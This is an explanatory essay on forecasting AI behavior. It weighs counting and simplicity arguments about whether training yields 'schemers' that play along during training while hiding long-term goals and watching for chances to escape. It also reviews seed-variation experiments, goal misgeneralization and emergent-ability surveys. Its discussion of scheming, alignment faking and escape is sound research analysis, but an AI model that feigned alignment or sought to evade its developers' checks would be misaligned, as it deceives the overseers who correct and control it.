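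The principle also gives contradictory answers for different descriptions of the same possibilities. In a standard example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. If all lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimeters. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do, because a cube with sides of 50 centimeters has an eighth of the volume of the largest cube. Knowing nothing about the cubes gives us no reason to prefer either answer. The artificial neuron described earlier has the same problem, because counting its functions and counting its weight settings give different probabilities for the same behavior.

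Evidence can also concentrate probability on a small share of the possibilities. A reviewer of the essay imagines a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all possible values for its chance of heads are wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. If all values were equally likely before the tosses, the range from 0.57 to 0.63 has about 95% of the probability afterward, though it covers only 6% of the possible values.

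Some philosophers keep a restricted form of the principle of indifference. Michael Huemer would apply it only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope don't accept his view, but they think it offers the best chance of separating the argument about goals from the one about overfitting. If an AI system had a "goal slot" whose content directed the rest of the system, its goals would explain its behavior. It might then be defensible to apply the principle to goals but not to behaviors.

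They doubt that training produces such a slot, because machinery that could serve any goal wastes resources that a specialized network could use for its actual task. They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system need not describe what the whole system does. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the planner searched more, it would find plans that happen to score well, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not start hacking its server or blackmailing the hospital's managers.

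This is a reasonable argument against expecting every inner objective to produce a schemer. It is less reassuring about unintended behavior in general, because an objective that doesn't produce a schemer can still lead to results nobody wanted, such as a hospital that never operates. Carlsmith also expects goals to be "messy", mixed up with habits and shortcuts rather than stored separately, and agrees that this would make it harder for gradient descent to turn a model into a schemer. But people have messy minds too, and they can still make long-term plans and hide them.

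### The comparison with creationism

Gyges likens counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, estimate that only one in 10^77 or one in 10^150 would work, and conclude that a working one could never have arisen by chance. In the best-known version, a protein is as likely to assemble itself as a tornado is to assemble a Boeing 747.

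The calculation wrongly treats a protein as the result of a single random draw. Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the useful ones, so improvements accumulate over generations. Working proteins also resemble one another. The proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96% alike, so the green one is fairly easy to make from the red one, though it would be very hard to make from scratch.

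Gyges finds the same mistake in an argument that Iris van Rooij and coauthors published in 2024. They held that a machine can't feasibly learn human-like conversation from data, partly because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. That reasoning would also rule out phone autocorrect. AI developers start from existing systems and data that people produced rather than drawing minds at random, so most of Yudkowsky's possible minds have no realistic chance of being built.

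The comparison works well against arguments from the space of all possible minds. It works less well against Carlsmith, who makes a similar point himself when he notes that most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, yet factories build cars. He counts only models that earn high reward, so selection has already ruled out the rest. Natural selection can find a working protein among astronomically many useless ones, but it doesn't favor either of two proteins that work equally well. If an intended goal and a schemer's goal produce the same behavior in training, rewarding that behavior doesn't favor either goal.

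Gyges grants that AI could be dangerous and that careless developers could cause a disaster. But he finds a sudden failure hard to imagine as long as developers move in small steps and study each system before building the next. How much this approach helps depends on whether studying a system reveals its goals.

### Counting programs or weights

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, replied that a sound counting argument counts programs or settings of the weights, not functions. Many programs compute the same function, especially when the function is simple, because a short program leaves more bits that can take any value without changing what the program does.

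In the addition example, suppose that all programs are 10,000 bits long and ignore any bits they don't need, and that a rule for addition takes 500 bits. A random program then adds correctly with probability at least 2^-500. By the bound given earlier for Guess and Check, a program drawn at random from those that fit all 992 training problems is wrong on more than half of all problems with probability below 2^-492. Counting programs therefore predicts that learning succeeds, so the comparison with overfitting doesn't refute this kind of count.

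The same count has not yet been shown to favor schemers. A participant in the discussion of the AI Optimists essay argued that it does, because "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness". If nothing specifies the goal, it would be determined by whatever bits happen to follow, which would almost never spell out the intended one.

Carlsmith's numbers help to test this. Suppose that a model knows 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, and could take any of them as its goal. A 50-bit code can then specify the intended concept. Random bits would match that code about once in 10^15 tries, so schemers have an advantage that is huge as a ratio but amounts to only 50 bits, or about six characters of text. A schemer also needs machinery for working out that it should play along and for recognizing when to stop. Every extra bit of program that this takes halves the number of schemers,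 so 51 extra bits would put them in the minority.

Carlsmith guesses that deciding to play along is fairly easy for a capable system, but that checking for a real chance to escape may be harder, particularly if developers set traps. The participant who compared the two specifications replied that anyone arguing about powerful AI already assumes it can plan long-term and deceive. If so, schemers might need very little extra machinery. Nobody has measured how much they would need, and an error of a few dozen bits would reverse the result.

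Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a neural network whose size is fixed in advance, so the volumes and densities in Scherlis and Belrose's formula are more relevant than arguments about bit strings. Counting possible goals doesn't estimate either quantity, and the small networks in the sampling experiments had no long-term goals to compare.

### What behavior in training can rule out

Some unintended goals are harder to remove than others. In the AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Natural selection can't favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, as long as the dots they meet are usually flies. Belrose and Pope reply that this doesn't matter, because selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

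An unintended goal can produce the right behavior until the situations change. A frog that snaps at dots, for example, would go hungry if it were surrounded by flying pellets. The remedy, where available, is to train on cases in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behavior. If each new training situation exposed half of the remaining unintended goals, fifty situations would reduce 2^50 alternatives to about one. Training can therefore be reliable and take little effort even when the number of possible wrong goals is enormous. The video game CoinRun provides a small example, in which moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels stopped a program from running to the right regardless of where the coin was.

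The method can't separate goals that never lead to different behavior in training. A capable schemer would answer correctly in all fifty situations whatever its ultimate goal, and so would a system with the intended goal, so the method would rule out none of these goals. An argument from the number of possible goals is therefore hardest to dismiss when it concerns scheming, but only if a system can scheme before training has given it an acceptable goal. Carlsmith points out that before a system can scheme, training penalizes long-term goals whenever they lead it to give up reward in the current episode. The gold coin collector would stop valuing other gold objects if it encountered them early enough and received no reward for them.

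### Simple goals and intended goals

A bias toward simple solutions explains why networks generalize better than one would expect from counting the functions that fit their training data, but it doesn't imply that they will acquire the goals people want. "Get gold things" is arguably simpler than "get gold coins", so when both fit the training data equally well, a network with this bias may learn the first even if people want the second.

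The AI Optimists essay says that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize as humans want, since it would otherwise have no economic value. This argument doesn't account for a selection effect, because companies sell the systems that turned out well, after choosing suitable tasks and adding data wherever earlier versions failed. Their success is good evidence that developers can often get the generalization they want when they can see the failures, but weaker evidence that training by itself is biased towards what humans want.

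Some people go further and argue that simplicity favors schemers. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, so gradient descent could find a very simple one for them, whereas a goal that fits the reward may be more complicated. Carlsmith notes that discussions of this are often vague about what "simple" means. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write out the algorithm that a model's weights carry out.

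Belrose and Pope answer with another comparison to overfitting. Outside its training data, an overfitting network could give the same output every time, which is simpler than adding correctly. But the network must still get the training problems right, so it needs either a table of answers, or a rule for addition plus a way to recognize when to stop using it. Either program is longer than the addition rule alone. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the simplicity argument, though a schemer also needs extra instructions for a similar reason.

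Carlsmith tries to compare the capacity a schemer could save by having a simpler goal with the extra reasoning that scheming requires. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up 0.0001% of the model's capacity, and a simpler goal could save no more than this. If the model can perform 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence and spends ten of them deciding to play along, it uses 0.1% of its steps. That is a thousand times the largest share of capacity it could save, so on these numbers scheming uses more resources than it saves.

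Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and it assumes that a given percentage of reasoning steps matters about as much to the model as the same percentage of parameters. If the model could do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or remember its decision between occasions, the disadvantage might nearly vanish. The calculation probably also overstates the saving in parameters. A schemer has to understand what its developers want in order to imitate it, so it would save only the difference between using that concept as its goal and using another concept it already has. Carlsmith also doubts that training on gold coins would make a system want to maximize hydrogen merely because hydrogen was the simplest possible target.

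### The evidence each side needs

Anyone who expects AI systems to have unintended goals because there are many such goals has to show how their number affects what training produces. One way would be to estimate how much of weight space each kind of goal occupies, and how strongly gradient descent favors it, in networks capable enough to have goals. Another would be to train many systems on data that fit several goals and record how often an unintended one results. A claim about scheming also needs evidence that systems come to understand their training, care about what happens after it, and see good behavior as a way to gain power. Counting the goals that would lead to scheming under those conditions can't show that any of the conditions hold.

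Refuting the counting argument is not enough to show that scheming is very unlikely. Success with images and addition shows that gradient descent strongly favors some solutions, but the relevant bias must also disfavor schemers. Anyone who relies on such a bias should specify and measure it. If the argument is that scheming takes too much computation, experiments should test whether the extra computation is noticeable in models that reason at length.

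The two published estimates also conflict less directly than they seem to. Carlsmith's 25% assumes a capable system that pursues goals coherently. The 0.1% in the AI Optimists essay covers future AI systems without that assumption, and the essay also expresses doubt that systems will have goals of the required kind. Good behavior in training would do little to settle the difference. If a capable schemer would behave as well as an honest system, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither estimate should change. Researchers need observations that are more probable with one kind of system than with the other, such as evidence from inside the network or from tests that a schemer can't recognize.

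## Experiments that repeat the same training with different random seeds

Researchers can run a training procedure many times, changing only the seed, and measure the share of runs that produce a given property. That share estimates the probability that the next run will produce it, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. Randomly sampling weights can't provide this estimate because it leaves out gradient descent, and neither can counting possible goals, since training makes some goals more likely than others.

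*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) defines the reference distribution as the probability distribution over finished weights that an architecture and a training method together determine. Each seed gives one draw from it. A few draws reveal little about rare results. If all of ten runs have a property, the true share of runs with that property could still be as low as 74%, since a share of 74% would produce ten out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10). If 200 runs all have the property, the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 98.5%.

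### Two clusters in an addition task

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards and got hints about which digits belong together, because earlier work had shown that transformers with both aids can handle numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any they trained on. The researchers increased the width of six-layer models and, separately, the depth of models with a fixed width, using 200 seeds at each size.

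An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. At many model sizes, the 200 scores fell into two clusters: runs that handled the longer numbers and runs that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. Over the same sizes, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

The exception was a sharp improvement between two and three layers. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (components that select which earlier parts of the text to use). Zhao and colleagues think these sizes mark the minimum capacity for the skill. Most runs began to succeed only in larger models, so a chart of typical runs would put the threshold too high.

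They also trained 250 models of each size, each with a different random seed, to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. Single-layer models were nearly perfect at the training length, but all of them failed at 60, regardless of width. With four layers, widening the models first lowered the average score and then raised it. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the initial drop came from a lower probability of success.

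### One run per size

Charts of ability against model size usually show one run at each size. Suppose that a run has a 10% chance of acquiring a skill at one size and a 60% chance at the next. A chart with one run at each size then has four possible results:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% |
| Fails | Fails | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% |
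| Succeeds | Fails | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% |

If 10% of smaller models and 60% of larger ones learn the skill, a chart of one run at each size shows a jump 54% of the time. A reader might wrongly conclude from the jump that only the larger size makes the skill possible. If the skill were impossible at the smaller size and certain at the larger one, the chart would always show a jump, so the likelihood ratio in favor of such a threshold is only 1/0.54, or less than 2. Ten runs at each size would distinguish this threshold from the 10% and 60% probabilities, under which the chance that all ten smaller models fail and all ten larger ones succeed is about 1 in 470.

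The same thing happens when the probability of success rises in small steps. If the probability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, a chart with one run per size will show a single clean jump from failure to success 57% of the time. With a second set of runs, the jump could easily appear at a different size.

Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of chart in their counting task. When they drew a line through the results of models that shared a seed number, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others an almost straight line, with the same data and settings. They chose to show the most extreme seeds, so these examples don't show how common each pattern is. Models of different sizes have unrelated starting weights even when they share a seed number, so each point on the chart is in effect a separate draw, as the calculation assumes. In a summary for the 2026 ICML machine learning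 conference, Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on a single model to judge what models of its size can do.

### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

Some researchers attribute sudden jumps to the choice of metric, and an all-or-nothing score could split similar runs into two groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition models using the loss, which varies smoothly with a model's predictions. They took the loss on the worst-predicted part of each answer and averaged it over problems. Averaging over all digits would have hidden failures, because even a failing model gets most digits right.

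The two clusters remained under a smooth measure, which should have merged them if the runs had differed only slightly and the scoring had exaggerated the difference. Successful runs gave high probability to every digit of a long answer, while failed runs typically went badly wrong on at least one. In the counting task, the failed runs' losses were more spread out and formed a wide hump.

### Language models with reset layers

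Training a language model from scratch 80 times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset only the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B in the experiment described earlier. When MMLU exam questions made up 10% of the data, the copies split into two clusters.

These clusters also persisted when the researchers measured loss on the exam. At 10%, a statistical test rejected a single hump (p < 0.001), and at 5% the loss revealed clusters among the low scorers that accuracy had concealed. The copies' loss on their training data formed one smooth hump, so the clusters weren't a side effect of general variation in how well training went. Three times larger, Qwen2.5-1.5B had no failing cluster with 10% exam questions. (The paper gives the number of seeds for the larger model as 80 in one place and 20 in another.)

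Because only the last layers were reset, all the copies inherited most of their weights from one original training run, and the experiment estimates the probability of success given that run. Retraining from scratch might produce more variation. The original model could already answer exam questions, and relearning a skill after losing a layer may be easier than learning it for the first time. The gap between the clusters mainly reflects whether copies answer in the required format, so it provides little evidence about how models acquire the knowledge that the exam tests.

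### Data that fit more than one rule

Zhao and colleagues also trained models from scratch on sentences that leave a rule of English grammar ambiguous. A model can turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, with the same result. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

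The question examples in training fit both rules, but the models also practiced copying sentences, some of which had a structure that encouraged the correct rule. When 90% of the copied sentences were of this kind, most six-layer models got every test question right, but some consistently followed the wrong rule and got every one wrong. Three-layer models scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Even when all the copied sentences encouraged the correct rule, models trained with some seeds learned the wrong one.

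A similar question in arguments about AI goals is how often training produces an unintended goal when the data fit several. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for a very simple kind of goal. They rewarded programs for reaching a yellow line in a small maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Of 100 programs that differed only in their seeds, most preferred the gem, but several had no preference and still moved around the maze competently. When the line was green instead of red, many programs preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

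The programs received each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so a program could learn to find the yellow line through either one, and nothing in training favored one over the other. In mazes with a black background, about as many programs preferred a red line as a green one, though many had no strong preference. A program's preference between red and green accounted for 56% of the variation in how the programs chose between the gem and the red line.

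Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 programs to reach a white line and looked for outliers. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. However, they made 22 measurements of each program, and a search through more than 11,000 numbers is likely to find a program that is unique in some way. The result doesn't establish a rate of 1 in 500 for any property chosen beforehand. It does show that a few runs can easily miss a rare property. If 1 in 500 programs had the property, ten runs would miss it about 98% of the time.

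### Runs that agree on familiar data

Runs can look almost identical until somebody tests them on unfamiliar data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies typically gave the same answer on 93% of the examples.

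The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that shared the same words but differed in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. The copies varied much less on another unfamiliar type, passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers". They nearly always took these to imply that the senators helped the managers, and none scored above 4%.

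McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally attractive stopping points, so small accidents determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used grammar and those that only compared words lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The order of the data alone can cause such a split. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that started from identical weights and saw the same examples in different orders. In the two setups that generalized best, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three unfamiliar test sets.

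Some apparent differences between seeds are noise from a limited set of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs each for two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test questions, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited questions was only 0.21. Real differences in ability therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance, and choosing the best seed on one set of questions barely helped on another set. For the larger model, whose training was unstable, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so real differences accounted for about 86% of the variance.

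### Repeated training of whole language models

BERT's copies shared their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated this stage too. It added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard tests was generally similar across seeds at a given size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

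Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, so ten runs are too few to establish how often models of this size fail. In both failed runs, summary statistics of the weights diverged from those of the other runs long before test scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computing time.

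Models trained with different seeds also answered individual questions differently even when their scores were similar. Agreement between two such models was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fehlauer and colleagues found that between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the predictions of text from different seeds became less alike while every model improved. Larger models then slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest ended up about as different from each other as at the start. Predictions differed most for rare words.

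Particular skills could also vary between seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some of the smaller Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten seeds learned to at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Whether training is "stable" therefore depends on whether the outcome is defined as a good overall score, one skill, or a particular set of answers.

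Experiments with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, differ in how much the seed affects the result. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the scores of a programming model with 32 billion weights had a standard deviation of less than half a point across three seeds, and varied much more between the training settings being compared. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three seeds trained for accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of whether a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning, so someone who trained only one model could have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

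Averages can hide variation in misbehavior between seeds. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested ways of keeping bad behavior learned in reinforcement learning from spreading to other situations. Misbehavior began at widely different times in different seeds. Only one method, a particular set of protective training documents, prevented the spread in every run. The other methods' failures matter to a developer who plans to release a single model, even if the average looks good. A few clean runs also can't rule out a moderate failure rate.

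### Explaining one run and explaining the share

Explaining why one run succeeded when an otherwise identical run with a different seed failed is different from explaining why 60% of runs succeed. Looking inside the two networks can partly explain why only one succeeded. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compared each model just before and just after it acquired a skill. Copying the later model's attention patterns into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. The model from a successful run can repeat a sequence because some of its attention heads have learned to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next.

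This explains how the successful run does the task and what a failed run lacks. It doesn't explain why those heads formed in one run and not in another that differed only in its seed, and there may be no better explanation than the seed. The seed is a poor explanation because it doesn't carry over to anything else. Knowing that seed 93 succeeded at one size doesn't help predict whether it will succeed at the next.

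The share of successes calls for an account of what all the runs have in common. Zhao and colleagues changed it by altering the width, depth and training data of their models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) offers a more exact account of a related property, the time at which heads that continue repeated sequences appear. With B as the number of text passages in each training batch and C as their length, it fits the number of training steps needed as

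steps = e^13.54 × B^−0.470 × C^−0.589

Doubling the batch size therefore makes the heads form about 28% earlier, and doubling the length of the passages makes them form about 33% earlier. The researchers checked the formula with three seeds in six settings, and it includes nothing specific to any individual run.

A property that appears with every seed doesn't need an explanation specific to one run. All the single-layer counting models failed on long sequences, so an unlucky batch in one model's training wouldn't explain the failure. Similarly, BERT's failure on passive sentences must come from something the 100 copies shared, such as their pretraining, their architecture or the examples, although repeating the same procedure can't show which of these is responsible.

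An outcome that looks like luck may also have a cause that nobody has measured yet. Suppose half of all starting weights have a feature that gives a run a 90% chance of success, and the other half give it a 30% chance. The overall success rate is still 60%, but a developer who could recognize the feature could raise her odds to 90% by choosing starting weights that have it. The maze programs' preferences looked arbitrary in a similar way until Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined the color channels. Their finding explains much of why one program chose the gem and another the line, but the seed is still the explanation for why each program came to rely on its channel.

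## Surveys of benchmark tasks and released models

Repeating a training run shows how often one procedure produces a property. To learn how common a property is across many tasks or models, researchers usually survey an existing collection, such as the tasks in a benchmark or the models that companies have released. This gives a base rate for that collection, but the rate may not hold elsewhere because someone chose the cases, sometimes after seeing how they turned out.

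### Counting sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, counted an ability as emergent if performance stayed close to guessing up to some model size and then rose well above it. Many of their examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Two of the co-authors went through 210 BIG-bench tasks and sorted them by hand. Counting the entries in their published lists gives these totals:

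| Performance as models grew | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Jumped only with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Rose smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| No model beat guessing | 45 | 21% |
| Anything else | 40 | 19% |

Of the 210 tasks, 67 (32%) showed a jump. A survey done before PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion weights, would have counted the 42 tasks in the second row as tasks that no model could do, and the share would have been 12%. The share also depends on which tasks are counted. Leaving out the last two rows raises it to 54%.

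Wei and colleagues set no numerical limit for "near-random" performance, because they thought any such limit would be subjective too. The two co-authors who labeled the tasks agreed on every one they called emergent, but others could judge differently. For example, they listed the periodic elements task as one where performance rises smoothly, while a later paper reproduces it as a published example of emergence.

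That later paper is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023). It also restates a formula that the creators of BIG-bench used to find jumps:

jump score = (highest performance − lowest performance) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in performance from one model size to the next. The jump score is negative if the best-performing model is smaller than the worst-performing one. Suppose that five models of increasing size get 25%, 26%, 25%, 26% and 70%. The range is 45 points and the typical step is 1 point, so the jump score is 45. If performance instead rises evenly from 25% to 69%, the jump score is only 4. If all the small models get exactly zero, the typical step is zero and the jump score is infinite, so a test too coarse to register small successes can produce a jump even if the models' underlying ability has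 not jumped.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the published jumps came from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. If its average loss per token is L, it gives the correct token a probability of roughly p = e^(−L). An exact-match test gives credit only when all k tokens of the answer are correct, so if errors on different tokens are independent,

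accuracy ≈ p^k

Here is an invented example in which the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size and the answer is ten tokens long.

| Weights | Loss per token | p | Exact-match accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 13.5% | 1.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 36.8% | 1.0 |
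| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens improve steadily from the first row, but exact-match accuracy stays close to zero until the third. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly get nothing right, and a researcher who had only the first two models might conclude that they could not do the task.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, the score stays at 0 as the model's probability for the correct option rises from 30% to 49%, then jumps to 1 by 51%. The Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and 1, improves throughout this increase.

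Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. They acknowledge that the independence assumption isn't true, but accuracy still fell with answer length at about the rate the formula implies.

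Schaeffer and colleagues then examined jumps that other researchers had claimed. BIG-bench's tasks use 39 preferred metrics. The jumps that Wei had labeled by hand appeared under only four of these, and more than 92% appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice grade. That share alone doesn't show that jumps are more common under those two metrics, because the same metrics might also score 92% of the tasks without jumps. Better evidence comes from changing only the metric. When they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade and used the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared.

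They could also produce apparent jumps by changing the measure of success. As small image networks grew, they became steadily better at recognizing single handwritten characters, but they appeared to acquire the ability suddenly when success required getting several characters right in a row.

### Replies to the metric argument

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and thought it incomplete. They rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit for text resembling the correct answer, and the jumps remained. But simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues indicate that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, themselves change sharply when the error rate per token changes a little, which weakens the objection.

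Wei and colleagues also found that, on six tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped, its loss had been falling even among models that did no better than guessing, as the metric argument implies. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the loss had fallen for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models assigned fewer extremely low probabilities overall. The losses for right and wrong options diverged only at the size where accuracy rose sharply. A smoothly falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that small models were getting closer to choosing the right answer.

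Quanta Magazine reported another objection, from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, that the metric argument doesn't show which metrics will improve abruptly or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. This seems right for multiple-choice questions, where predicting the jump requires knowing in advance when the correct option will overtake the others. It is less of a problem for exact match, because a researcher who can extrapolate p to a larger model can calculate p^k and so predict the jump.

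People also sometimes care about the metric that jumps, such as whether a sum is exactly right, even when the number of wrong digits has been falling smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. They claim that researchers' choices created some of the reported emergent abilities, not that language models cannot have any. Other work suggests that some are real. Zhao and colleagues' successful and failed runs stayed apart even under a smooth measure, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites research from 2024 that ties jumps to the point where a model's loss falls below a threshold.

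### How often performance follows a trend

A jump is only one way for performance to be unpredictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and asked how many followed a simple curve. They took a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, and checked whether task performance fit

performance = a × e^(c × perplexity) + b

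where a, b and c are constants fitted for each task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. The other 28 included some that got worse in better models, some that rose and fell, some too noisy to read, some with no trend and some with a sudden rise. It would therefore be a mistake to read the other 61% as the share of tasks with emergent abilities.

The result for a task also depended on how researchers had trained and tested the models. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten of the tasks and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. One group had used fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no visible trend because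 its models were too similar in overall quality.

The text used to measure perplexity also mattered. One training collection appeared to lead to better results on a question-answering task than another when perplexity was measured on web text, but the order reversed when it was measured on program code. Lourie and colleagues say their figure describes current practice and that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

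Later findings are mixed. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), task performance is generally much noisier than loss, though in controlled experiments accuracy often follows a simple power law in the amount of computing used for training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. Surveys of released models rarely compare models trained on the same data, since different companies use different data.

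*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance averaged over many tasks rises smoothly, while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. The average trend can therefore help predict how good the next model will be overall, but not how good it will be at one dangerous skill. The evidence is thinnest for difficult tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tried earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming.

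Some of the successes also involve a selection effect. One method in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* fits its curve only to models that already do better than chance. The curve may be accurate above that level, but it can't be used to predict where improvement will begin.

### Searching through many tasks

Suppose that researchers examine 200 tasks and that each has a 5% chance of showing a spurious jump, perhaps because the test is noisy or one training run was lucky. They should expect ten spurious jumps. The chance of finding at least one is over 99.99%, so a single jump picked out of the 200 charts is no evidence that any ability is emergent. (In the terms used earlier, picking one chart out of 200 takes up to 7.6 bits, to be set against the surprise of what it shows.)

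If 5% of tasks showed spurious jumps, BIG-bench's 210 tasks would have produced ten or eleven. Wei and colleagues found 67, so chance at that rate can't account for most of them. But the 5% rate is an assumption, and the results aren't independent across tasks. The same few models were tested on every task, and each size in a family was normally trained only once. If the largest model's training run turned out unusually well by chance, dozens of tasks could show jumps together.

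Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same worry on a larger scale. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though the paper gives the total as about a million. Either way, a researcher free to choose the combination could find almost any curve.

The sorted lists of BIG-bench tasks can be used to estimate a base rate because they include tasks on which performance rose smoothly or never rose, which a list of successes leaves out. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* is a list of successes from several sources, including 67 tasks from BIG-bench, about a third of that benchmark, and 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier. If the 67 tasks had come from a search through 2,000, the list would look the same, but they would be only 3.4% of the total, which is less than spurious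 jumps alone would produce at the assumed rate.

The 51 jumps on MMLU may also reflect fewer than 51 separate discoveries, because all the subjects use the same kind of question. A model that learns to handle the format could improve on most of them at once.

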